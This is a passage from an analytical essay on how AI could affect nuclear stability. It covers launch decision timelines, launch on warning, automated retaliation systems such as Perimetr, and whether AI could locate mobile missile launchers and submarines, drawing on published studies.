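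The distinction is sound, but a state that plans to use a few nuclear weapons to halt a war may be more sensitive to conventional attack than one that only wants to retaliate. Retaliation requires only enough communications to send one prepared order. Press explains that leaders who want to halt a war must still know, after days of bombing, where the front is and which of their own weapons have survived. They must also be able to plan a limited strike, send the order, see what it achieves and then negotiate. Modest damage to the command network could prevent all of that, so the leaders might disperse weapons, delegate authority or fire while they still could. AI would matter here if it helped the stronger side to win quickly while dismantling the loser's command network. Press ranked the dangers in 2019 with little reference to AI. He thought it would be surprising if a major conventional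 war in Korea did not go nuclear, considered the risk in the Baltic lower but still very worrisome, and judged a US–China war in the western Pacific worth serious study.

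## Does AI leave leaders less time to decide, or more?

The claim that AI leaves leaders less time to think can refer to three different things. Missile flight time is how long a weapon takes to arrive. Assessment time is how long warning crews need to detect a launch and judge whether it is real. The pace of the conventional battle is how quickly one side can lose ships, territory or command posts before anyone fires a nuclear weapon. Missile flight and assessment take minutes, while a campaign takes days or weeks. AI could make the campaign much faster without shortening missile flight time.

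### Working out decision time

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019) sets out, minute by minute, the American procedure for responding to an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Bruce Blair was a Minuteman missile launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a leading critic of plans for fast launch.

In his timeline, a satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch. Warning crews have until minute 4 to report how confident they are that the threat is real. If their confidence is medium or high, officers spend the next five minutes reaching the president and any advisers they can find. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, then takes a minute to explain the threat and the options. The president can deliberate from minute 10 to minute 17. After that, the order has to go out, crews have to check it, and the missiles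 need about five minutes to leave their silos. Russian warheads begin to land at minute 27.

Ten minutes pass before the president can start to deliberate, and launching takes another ten, which leaves a decision time of:

27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes

| Step | Minutes | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 1 | Hardly, because the engine has to burn before a sensor can see it |
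| Crews assess the data | 3 | Yes |
| Officers reach and brief the president | 6 | Slightly, with better displays and summaries |
| The president gives the order and the Pentagon sends it | 3 | Slightly |
| Crews check the order and prepare the missiles | 2 | Only by removing the crews |
| The missiles leave their silos | 5 | No |

Other estimates differ. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who give the president less than ten minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, and stresses how much of the half-hour is spent establishing that an attack is under way.

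A submarine can fire from much closer. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) put the flight time of one Soviet submarine missile at about 13 minutes over 2,300 kilometres. A newer type needed 13 to 15 minutes to cover 2,700 to 3,000 kilometres. If Blair's steps still took a total of 20 minutes, they would last 7 minutes longer than the 13-minute flight, so the president could not save the silos even by deciding instantly.

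The CIA was more concerned about bomber bases and command centres than about silos. If the president only has to send an order before a warhead reaches Washington, crews elsewhere can check the order and launch afterwards. That removes the last seven minutes of the procedure. With a 13-minute flight, the president has 13 − 10 − 3 = 0 minutes to decide, or two if the flight takes 15. Officers would probably cut corners, and Blair mentions that the head of Strategic Command might simply call the president's mobile phone.

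A missile on a flatter path could arrive sooner still. The CIA calculated that a Soviet missile fired this way would need just over nine minutes to travel 1,850 kilometres, but doubted that the Soviet Union could fire one without redesigning the guidance, the submarine's fire-control system and the warhead's heat protection. A decade later, in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) judged that existing American and ex-Soviet missiles could attack bomber bases on such a path from about 2,000 kilometres. They proposed restricting test flights to prevent such attacks.

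The seven-minute window matters less than it first appears because it applies only to missiles in silos. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start launching at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president who lets the window pass may lose about 400 silo-based missiles but still has the submarines at sea. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, notes that successive administrations have kept the option of launching on warning but have had a policy of not relying on it. According to the study, a president would feel strong pressure to use that option only if a massive attack on American nuclear forces looked likely to succeed, which it considers extremely unlikely.

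### Where software could save minutes

AI would most clearly save time in the three minutes that crews spend assessing satellite data. If software did this instantly, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. But those extra minutes would come before ground radars, the second source of evidence, pick up the missiles. That happens only between minutes 10 and 15, when the missiles are in mid-flight, and faster software cannot make it happen sooner.

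A state could gain more time by not waiting for the radars, but it would lose its best check on a faulty satellite. China may face this trade-off. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds that Chinese experts are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones, and warns that this optimism could undermine the practice of requiring two physically different kinds of sensor to agree. The United States makes a similar trade-off for regional attacks. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a warning doctrine that accepts possible false warnings to gain more time to alert forces.

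An attacker could use AI to lengthen the assessment, for example by generating false signals that crews have to rule out. Some weapons may avoid detection. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably go unnoticed until they hit, leaving leaders no time to decide.

AI might give leaders the most extra time before anyone launches. Chambers and colleagues recommend better detection of the signs that an adversary is preparing to attack, so that officials can work out their options earlier. Software that detected unusual activity at missile bases might give them hours. Leaders could use those hours for diplomacy or for a first strike. The same study describes warning of an imminent attack as one of the circumstances in which the United States might consider destroying enemy nuclear weapons before their owner can use them.

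The last step, in which missile crews carry out a launch order, is already short, and its length has depended on rules as much as on machinery. The contractor McDonnell Douglas once calculated that Minuteman crews needed 11 minutes to receive, check and carry out an order. Air Force doctrine had set that interval so that no crew would launch before all the others were ready. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, recalled that in his time it took three minutes at most.

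For these reasons, the 90-second American decision process that two Chinese military researchers projected looks implausible unless the United States dropped most of the human steps in the table. But Chinese planners cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon would use a faster warning system to give the president more time or to launch sooner.

### Would faster battles lead to faster nuclear postures?

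The argument that AI reduces decision time rests mainly on conventional war. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, has written about the problem since at least *When Speed Kills*, his 2019 article on autonomous weapons. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) gives both the argument and a reply to it.

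Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before an opponent can respond. A government facing such an enemy may fear losing so quickly that it has no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons, even about using them before a strike kills its leaders. It may therefore adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation before any war begins. Other fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, could create the same incentive. Horowitz thinks AI differs because leaders may also trust it too much and hand their judgement over to it. Time pressure makes this worse because it tends to make people rely on intuition rather than deliberate reasoning. McDermott (2026), who studies the psychology of leaders, likewise expects AI and hypersonic missiles to add to time pressure and misperception.

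In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, Johnson expects automation to appeal most to authoritarian governments that doubt their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Such a government may also fear a coup and want as few people as possible involved in a launch. He mentions North Korea, Pakistan and China, though he finds no evidence that Beijing has delegated launch authority in case a first strike kills its leaders. Jamestown considers it unlikely that China maintains an automated retaliation system.

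The argument is weaker than it sounds if the conventional attack leaves the nuclear forces and their commanders alone. If AI let one side win a campaign in two days instead of two weeks, the losing government would have 12 fewer days for diplomacy, which is a serious loss. But it would still have two days, roughly 400 times the window in Blair's timeline.

A fast battle leaves leaders only minutes to make a nuclear decision when it threatens them or their links to the weapons. Pakistan came close to this in May 2025, when an Indian cruise missile approached Nur Khan air base. Pakistani forces had so little time because the missile was fast and had a short distance to travel, and neither depended on AI.

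Horowitz replies that software able to recognise a launch sooner could "buy back time" for the leader, who could then think more slowly and would be less likely to order a hasty strike on a false warning. He also doubts that militaries would rush to automate, because they want weapons that work and leaders generally dislike giving up control over escalation. But the extra minutes are useful only if the leader trusts the software and has good reason to (see "Would a human in control catch a machine's mistake?").

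Horowitz does not think there is enough evidence to choose between the two arguments. He predicts that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. This fits the arithmetic above, since a president with secure submarines does not have to decide within the seven minutes. It also means that AI may do the most harm by making leaders doubt that their weapons would survive, rather than by speeding up decisions.

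### What governments did when warning time shrank

Missiles have cut leaders' decision time far more than AI seems likely to. A bomber needs hours to reach its target. In Blair's timeline, bombers based in the United States begin their attacks 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The president can also call them back, which is impossible with a ballistic missile.

In a study from around 1960, the National Security Council's planning board was confident that radars across the Arctic would give enough warning of Soviet bombers for the United States to get its own into the air. But the new radars for detecting missiles would give only 15 minutes' warning. The board doubted that the United States should ever fire missiles it could not recall based on a warning system alone.

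### Better sensors and launch on warning

Satellites gave American leaders more time to decide, which is roughly what Horowitz hopes AI will do. From the early 1970s, satellites could detect a Soviet missile launch almost at once, which raised the warning time from 15 minutes to nearly 30 even though the missiles flew no slower.

The armed forces used much of that time to prepare for a quicker launch. Blair recalled practising launch on warning "a hundred times" between 1972 and 1974, just as the satellites began operating. By 1979 the nuclear war plan included an option to launch while under attack. Records published by the National Security Archive suggest a similar sequence in the Soviet Union, although the evidence is thinner. Soviet officials at first ruled out launch on warning because their sensors were not good enough, but Blair argued that it became central to their posture as the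 sensors improved.

China may be following the same path in its shift towards launch on warning, which Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes as a major departure from decades of policy.

This history complicates the hopeful case for AI. Better warning gives leaders more time, but it also makes launch on warning possible for a state that previously had to wait out an attack, and that state could then launch in response to a false alarm.

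The United States did not have to respond this way. In 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara refused to deploy the first warning satellites, partly because hardened silos made early warning less important. By one account, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held office, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough would survive.

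Later officials disagreed about whether the option to launch on warning made war less likely. Harold Brown, who became defense secretary in 1977, thought it would deter a Soviet attack, since the attacker might hit only empty silos. William Odom, a White House military aide, wanted to cancel it, arguing that the warning systems were not reliable enough and that the American missiles would themselves hit empty Soviet silos. A critique from inside the Carter administration accepted that a president could decide within minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". Under Ronald Reagan's directive, the United States would not rely on launch on warning but would keep Moscow unsure whether it might do it.

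No president has ever launched on warning, so both sides can claim the record supports them. Brown's argument is hard to test because nobody knows whether Moscow would otherwise have attacked. The danger Odom described is easier to document, since both superpowers received false warnings of attack. The option to launch on warning probably made a deliberate attack a little less attractive and an accidental war more likely. How much more likely depends on how often false warnings would have got past the people checking them.

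### Airborne alert, the hotline and the Pershing II

From the start of the 1960s until 1968, the United States kept some nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock. A surprise attack on their bases could not destroy these bombers, so the president had less reason to hurry. The flights were a sound answer to the problem of warning time, but they made accidents more frequent. B-52s crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material. Thule also had an important missile-warning radar, and if the crash had destroyed it, the sudden loss could have looked like the start of an attack. The United States ended the flights after the Thule crash.

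Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, at first a teleprinter link, in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It let leaders explain their actions sooner, though it did not lengthen a missile's flight time. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to a damaged American ship, not joining the fighting. An opponent could have misread such a fast military move, and explaining it took little effort. The hotline probably made war less likely, though nobody can say by how much. It could do the same during a fast battle between forces that use AI, provided that the leaders on each side know what their own systems are doing.

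The dispute over the Pershing II was about warning time from the start. NATO began deploying this accurate American missile in West Germany in late 1983, and Soviet leaders feared that it could hit command posts in the western Soviet Union in less than about ten minutes. The United States replied that the missile's range, about 1,800 kilometres, was too short to reach Moscow, and that Soviet SS-20 missiles already posed a similar threat to Western Europe. By the American timings in Blair's account, a missile arriving in ten minutes would land just as the briefing ended. Soviet procedures may have been faster, but they could hardly have left much time to think.

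The Soviet Union walked out of arms talks when the deployment began. Four years later, the two governments agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By removing the weapons with the shortest flight times, the treaty restored minutes of decision time that no improvement in sensors could have provided. But it followed a change in Soviet leadership and a general improvement in relations, so it is weak evidence that governments will give up fast weapons while relations are bad.

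### Perimetr and the option to wait

Perimetr, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leaders' deaths, was another response to the fear of a sudden attack. Schwartz and Horowitz's 2026 study of automated threats describes how it worked. Once someone activated it, the system monitored radiation, ground shocks and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked for a communications link to the leadership, and if the link was dead, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. According to most accounts, rockets would then broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

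Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, though Johnson cites a 2011 interview in which the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed that it was operational.

The Soviet Perimetr system could have made a hasty launch less likely. Launch on warning requires a leader to decide before the first explosion, when waiting might mean losing the ability to fire. Perimetr was designed to act only after an explosion, so a Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could activate it and wait.

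The system could also have given a junior officer the power to start a nuclear war if communications were damaged and the sensors gave a false reading. Because Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, it could do little to deter an American attack. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needs a similar system. The case is weaker for a country whose submarines can already retaliate after an attack on its capital.

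### Are automated threats more believable?

A government could also automate a launch to frighten an opponent into giving way. A nuclear threat against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. A leader who hands the decision to a computer gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. The leader has chosen to leave no time to decide, and the opponent must decide whether to risk triggering the launch.

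*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether this would work. In its scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

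They ran the experiment three times:

- In September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher if NATO attacked. The share strongly opposed to a NATO attack was 20 per cent, against 10.9 per cent for the ordinary threat.
- In February 2024, about 1,060 members of the public read a milder version, without the statement that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. The automated threat was again more credible. Its effect on willingness to back down pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.
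- In October 2024, 117 British members of parliament read both versions in random order. Support for a NATO attack was about nine points lower under the automated threat. But they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases.

The results for the politicians are puzzling because the threat influenced them even though they didn't think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar technology, or may have thought that automation would make backing down easier to justify to voters. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), a later article for a wider audience, they simply write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That is true of the first public sample but overstates the findings for the politicians, whose reactions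 matter more.

In the scenario, intelligence agencies had also confirmed that the automated system was switched on. In a real crisis, the hardest question for a government would be whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a way to override the machine. Even with the intelligence confirmation, between 42 and 47 per cent of the first sample supported a NATO attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend building such a system. The public participants in the first study also rated an accidental Russian launch over 13 points more likely under automation, a rise about as large as the gain in credibility. The politicians' ratings of accident risk did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz think the politicians may have had more faith in the testing a country would do before switching such a system on. But in the scenario, a signal from an early-warning system would trigger the launch, so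 a false alarm could have started a nuclear war even if NATO had done nothing.

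## Can AI find the missiles and submarines that must survive a first strike?

Most of the weapons meant for a second strike survive by moving and hiding. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on heavy trucks called road-mobile launchers. These shelter in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move between hiding places at night or under thick cloud. The United States has no road-mobile missiles because the public would not accept them, and its most secure weapons are on submarines. Britain's nuclear weapons are all on submarines.

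Seawater stops radar almost completely, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea is full of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater.

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI could overcome these defences. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, they said AI probably won't let one nuclear power disarm another but may set off an arms race. Others think missiles and submarines are already getting harder to hide.

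### From a sighting to a hit

An attacker must complete a chain of six steps for every launcher. It must detect an object that might be a launcher, distinguish it from a lorry or a decoy, and track it as it moves. It must then pass the position to a weapon, strike before the position is out of date, and confirm the result in time to try again if the weapon missed.

AI helps most with the first three steps, and the fifth is harder than it sounds. Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 km/h and the attacker's missile takes 20 minutes to arrive. The launcher can be 13.3 kilometres away by then, in any direction, so it may be anywhere in an area of

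π × 13.3² ≈ 560 square kilometres

This area grows with the square of both the launcher's speed and the time it has to move. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes, and one driving at 60 km/h could be anywhere within about 1,260 after 20 minutes. A circle overstates the area for a launcher that has to stay on the road, but even then an attacker would need a lot of warheads. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if the launcher can choose between roads or drive across country.

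Firing a dozen warheads at each of 100 launchers would use 1,200 of the roughly 1,800 warheads that the United States has deployed. Firing three dozen at each would take 3,600, twice the number deployed.

The attacker could instead send the target's new positions to the missile in flight. The United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or even divert the warhead. Its ballistic-missile warheads also cannot manoeuvre once they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch. So even with perfect tracking, today's American ballistic missiles could not follow a moving truck. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that the attacker would need either a very large barrage or a new generation of long-range missiles. That generation could include the manoeuvring gliders that worry Johnson.

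### Why Lieber and Press think hiding is getting harder

Lieber and Press (2017) make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy in *The New Era of Counterforce*. They argue that states have protected their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having many of them, and that all three methods are becoming less effective.

According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary written for the Belfer Center, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, if an attacker aimed two such warheads at each of 200 silos and the warheads failed independently, only two silos would survive on average. Arsenals have also shrunk since the Cold War, so an attacker has fewer targets to hit.

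Their evidence that hiding has become harder is less precise. They point to better radar satellites, drones, ground sensors and signals interception, and to computers that pass the results to commanders faster. They concede that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge", and they expect the most powerful countries to keep forces that can survive, while weaker states with small arsenals struggle to do so. The dispute is therefore narrower than the phrase "new era" suggests, since a sceptic could agree that North Korea's launchers are in danger and still think Russia's are safe.

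Lieber and Press mention AI only as one of several advances that add to the effect of better sensors, but Winter-Levy explains what it might contribute. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It could train recognition software on its many pictures of the launchers, some of which China parades through Beijing. Even if the software could not pinpoint a launcher, an attacker would need far fewer warheads if it ruled out nine-tenths of the places where the launcher might be.

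The software still needs images to analyse. Ordinary camera satellites can photograph the ground only in daylight and through fairly clear skies, conditions that hold over land about 30 per cent of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they used to be extremely expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. The system could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

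Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5–10 million each, so a thousand would cost $5–10 billion before launch. Each covers about a hundredth of the area that a satellite in the 2007 study would have covered. Even so, Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the Earth's surface persistently. But *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's doctoral thesis at MIT, finds that tracking launchers from space would take 50 or more satellites and a few hundred billion dollars.

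AI might also lower the cost of a disarming strike. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that such strikes have been physically possible but unaffordable, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold. His argument depends on one state having a large general lead in AI (see "Does the Cold War record carry over to AI?").

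### How close to perfect an attacker has to be

An attacker that wants to disarm its enemy has to destroy every weapon, or nearly every one. If it destroys each of 100 launchers independently with probability *q*, the chance that none survives is *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers surviving, on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
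| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A 95 per cent success rate would be extraordinary in any conventional air campaign, yet it almost guarantees that some launchers survive. Even to reach that rate, an attacker would have to get each of the first five steps in the chain right about 99 times in 100, since 0.99⁵ is about 0.95. To reach the rate in the last row, it would have to get each step right about 99.98 per cent of the time. Confirming the results would allow a second attempt, but by then the surviving launchers might have fired.

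Submarines leave an attacker even less room for error. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would spoil any victory.

Missile defence would reduce the share of launchers an attacker needs to destroy, because it could intercept missiles fired by those that survive. Suppose an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each surviving launcher fires one missile. Without defences, five missiles would hit the attacker on average, and its chance of escaping altogether would be 0.6 per cent. If defences stopped 80 per cent of the missiles, the average would fall to one and the chance of escaping would rise to 37 per cent.

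An 80 per cent success rate against Russia or China is far beyond what anyone expects soon. An interceptor has to hit a warhead travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, within a flight of half an hour, and the warhead may arrive among decoys that cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States could spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data about enemy decoys, and the enemy can hide that data or falsify it by staging misleading tests.

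### When one failure affects every launcher

The table treats the risk to each launcher as independent. But launchers share commanders, radio links and hiding procedures, so a single failure could expose many of them at once.

Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its hackers have penetrated the network through which the launchers report their positions. If they have, it can destroy each launcher with probability 0.999. If they haven't, perhaps because the defender noticed them and is feeding them false positions, the probability falls to 0.5. Averaged over both cases, the attacker has about a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, as in the first row of the table. But the chance that none survives is now

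0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81 per cent

instead of 0.6 per cent. Anyone who calculated the safety of these launchers one by one would badly underestimate the danger.

The shared risk also changes the attacker's gamble. With separate risks, the attacker could be almost sure that a few launchers would survive. With the shared risk, it would probably destroy them all, but would have a one-in-ten chance of facing about 50. A leader who already expected to be attacked might find the second gamble more attractive, though a cautious one might not.

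States can guard against shared failures by running several networks on different software and frequencies, and Winter-Levy expects them to spend heavily on this. They can also arrange for retaliation without a network. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a cyberattack on a command network would be most useful for delaying a response while other weapons looked for the launchers. He also thinks AI's effect is hardest to judge in cyber operations.

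The attacker also risks many failures from a single flaw, because it cannot rehearse. Testing its malware on the enemy's real network might look like the start of a war, and a simulated network is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which is a closely guarded secret. Software that recognises launchers has the same problem. If it has learned to look for the wrong feature, that error will probably make it miss many launchers. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe a claim that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were.

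### Decoys, lorries and false alarms

Experience so far gives that president reasons for doubt. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle. It worked well under those conditions. When testers gave it data from a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting a success rate of 90 per cent. The test took place by 2021 and image recognition has improved since, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of today's software. The program's overconfidence is more worrying, because a commander who didn't know about it could not correct for it.

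False alarms are a problem even for very accurate software, because ordinary vehicles vastly outnumber missile launchers. If there are a million ordinary vehicles for each launcher, a program that mistakes only one in 10,000 of them for a launcher would produce about 100 false targets for every real one. An attacker looking for 100 launchers would have to rule out about 10,000 false targets, probably while the real launchers were moving.

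The defender can make detection harder, often cheaply, by putting netting over roads, building decoys or simply driving its launchers faster. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile whose launcher looked from the outside like a common articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite images, an analyst could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real ones. Researchers have also shown that small changes to an image can make recognition software misclassify it, and that a change designed to fool one program often fools others. The defender could therefore develop such changes on its own software without seeing the attacker's.

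Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who co-wrote its study of AI and nuclear war, takes this argument further in his book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He thinks AI may make deception more effective and so favour the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites his phrase for this, a "fog of war machine". For example, satellites can locate a launcher or command post by its radio transmissions, but Fetter and Sankaran suggest that generative AI could produce convincing false ones, and that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one.

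Deception has limits too. A decoy that fools a camera may not fool a radar or an infrared sensor, and an attacker with all three can compare their readings. The defender also cannot be sure its decoys work, since the attacker will not reveal which ones it has seen through. Still, uncertainty on both sides favours the defender, because an attacker that needs to be nearly certain before it acts can be deterred by doubt.

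How well launchers survive also depends on how well their crews hide them. MacDonald's thesis, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (2023), argues that existing scholarship greatly underestimates how hard mobile missiles are to track because it assumes that crews will operate them poorly. It finds that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat space radar. The criticism is fair for studies that leave out the defender's response, but assuming that crews will do everything right would be just as wrong. In 1960 the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall found that Soviet bombers had no crews on alert and took six to eight hours just to load, which made them "sitting ducks". A state that rarely sends its launchers out of their garrisons in peacetime has much the same weakness, however well they could hide in principle.

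In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a planned American radar system could persistently follow China's DF-31 launchers. He still concluded that their survival was "not guaranteed", because the United States had so many warheads to use against them.

### Could sensors make the ocean transparent?

People have long predicted that new sensors would make submarines easy to find. In 1987 the analyst Tom Stefanick was already examining whether radar satellites could spot the waves a submarine makes on the surface. In 2017 *New Scientist* reported that a Chinese magnetic detector might close the South China Sea to submarines. Researchers at the Australian National University judged in 2020 that the oceans were likely to become transparent by the 2050s. Pimpale's version combines radar satellites with others that shine lasers into the water, which he says could reveal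 submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines.

Better software can't overcome the physical limits on finding submarines with radar satellites. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point the radar. Images from wide-area radar scans are about ten times coarser. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves, according to Fetter and Sankaran. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deep, so the method would work mainly against submarines whose crews made mistakes.

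Magnetic sensors respond to a submarine's steel hull, but the hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor must be 1,000 times more sensitive to detect a submarine from ten times as far away. Conventional sensors can detect a well-protected missile submarine from a few hundred metres. The best quantum sensors, which use quantum states that are sensitive to tiny disturbances, might reach a few kilometres, with a theoretical limit of about 10 kilometres. At these ranges, they would have to pick out the submarine's signal from natural variations in the Earth's magnetic field that are many orders of magnitude larger. Machine learning might help with this.

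Suppose engineers build a reliable sensor with a range of 5 kilometres. American missile submarines can reach targets in Russia from almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean. Each sensor covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area continuously would take nearly 4 million of them. Searching it once a day would take about 10,000 aerial drones in constant flight, comparable to the number of commercial aircraft in the air at any moment, or 100,000 underwater drones, comparable to the number of ships at sea. Between searches, a submarine moving at only 5 knots could travel more than 200 kilometres.

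These numbers come from calculations rather than trials at sea, and navies keep the relevant measurements secret. Almost nothing is public about how well they can reduce a submarine's magnetic field. The usual assumption is a reduction of 95 to 99 per cent. If the remaining field were ten times stronger or weaker than assumed, the detection range would change only by a factor of about two, because the field weakens with the cube of distance. The conclusion about searching whole oceans therefore does not depend much on the secret figure.

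Following a submarine is a separate problem from finding it. Most underwater drones have limited endurance, and they cannot communicate far without giving themselves away. Fetter and Sankaran think that only a nuclear-powered drone could match a missile submarine's speed and endurance. The submarine could also release hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys, or its navy could play recordings of submarine noise underwater. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has tested a long-range underwater drone called Manta Ray that might one day help with tracking, though this remains unproven.

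AI's best chance of finding submarines is probably to combine many weak clues. Winter-Levy describes software that would merge sonar, magnetic readings, radar images, intercepted messages and reports from spies, so that no single source would have to locate the submarine. AI might also help hackers break into the systems navies use to communicate with their submarines. He doubts this would be enough, because oceans are getting noisier and submarines quieter, and many of the sensors would have to sit in waters where the enemy could sabotage them. Stefanick, whose more recent work Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

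How hard a submarine is to find depends on geography as much as technology. The figure of 300 million square kilometres applies to American submarines, which sail straight into two oceans. Russian and Chinese missile submarines generally stay closer to home, so there is much less water to search. Chinese boats heading for the open Pacific may also have to pass through narrow waters such as the Luzon Strait, where a line of short-range sensors could help detect them. But Russia and China can protect nearby waters with their own ships, aircraft and sensors. The size of the ocean is therefore a good reason to think American submarines would survive a first strike, but a weaker reason to think Chinese ones would.

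### Soviet submarines and Iraqi Scuds

The United States has tracked an adversary's second-strike forces before, and this is the history that most challenges sceptics. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) uses declassified and other records to show that American intelligence could track Soviet forces that outside experts thought were impossible to find.

The Navy's main tool was SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. It worked because sound can travel for hundreds of miles along the layer of water where it moves slowest. Sound moves faster above this layer, where the water is warmer, and below it, where the pressure is higher, so sound waves bend back towards the layer. SOSUS could not locate a submarine exactly, but it narrowed the area that aircraft and attack submarines had to search.

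Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. American submarines waited there and followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. They followed so closely that they collided with the Soviet boats at least three times in 1970 alone. The physicist Richard Garwin had called it "inconceivable" that the Navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long. Lieber and Press say that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

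Long and Green give an earlier example, in which the US armed forces questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and drew up target maps from what they said. Yet in the 1950s most strategists at RAND believed that the United States could not find Soviet air bases. Their colleague Marshall complained that they looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences who knew better. Today's public estimates could be wrong in the same way, since the people who know most about tracking submarines are not allowed to publish.

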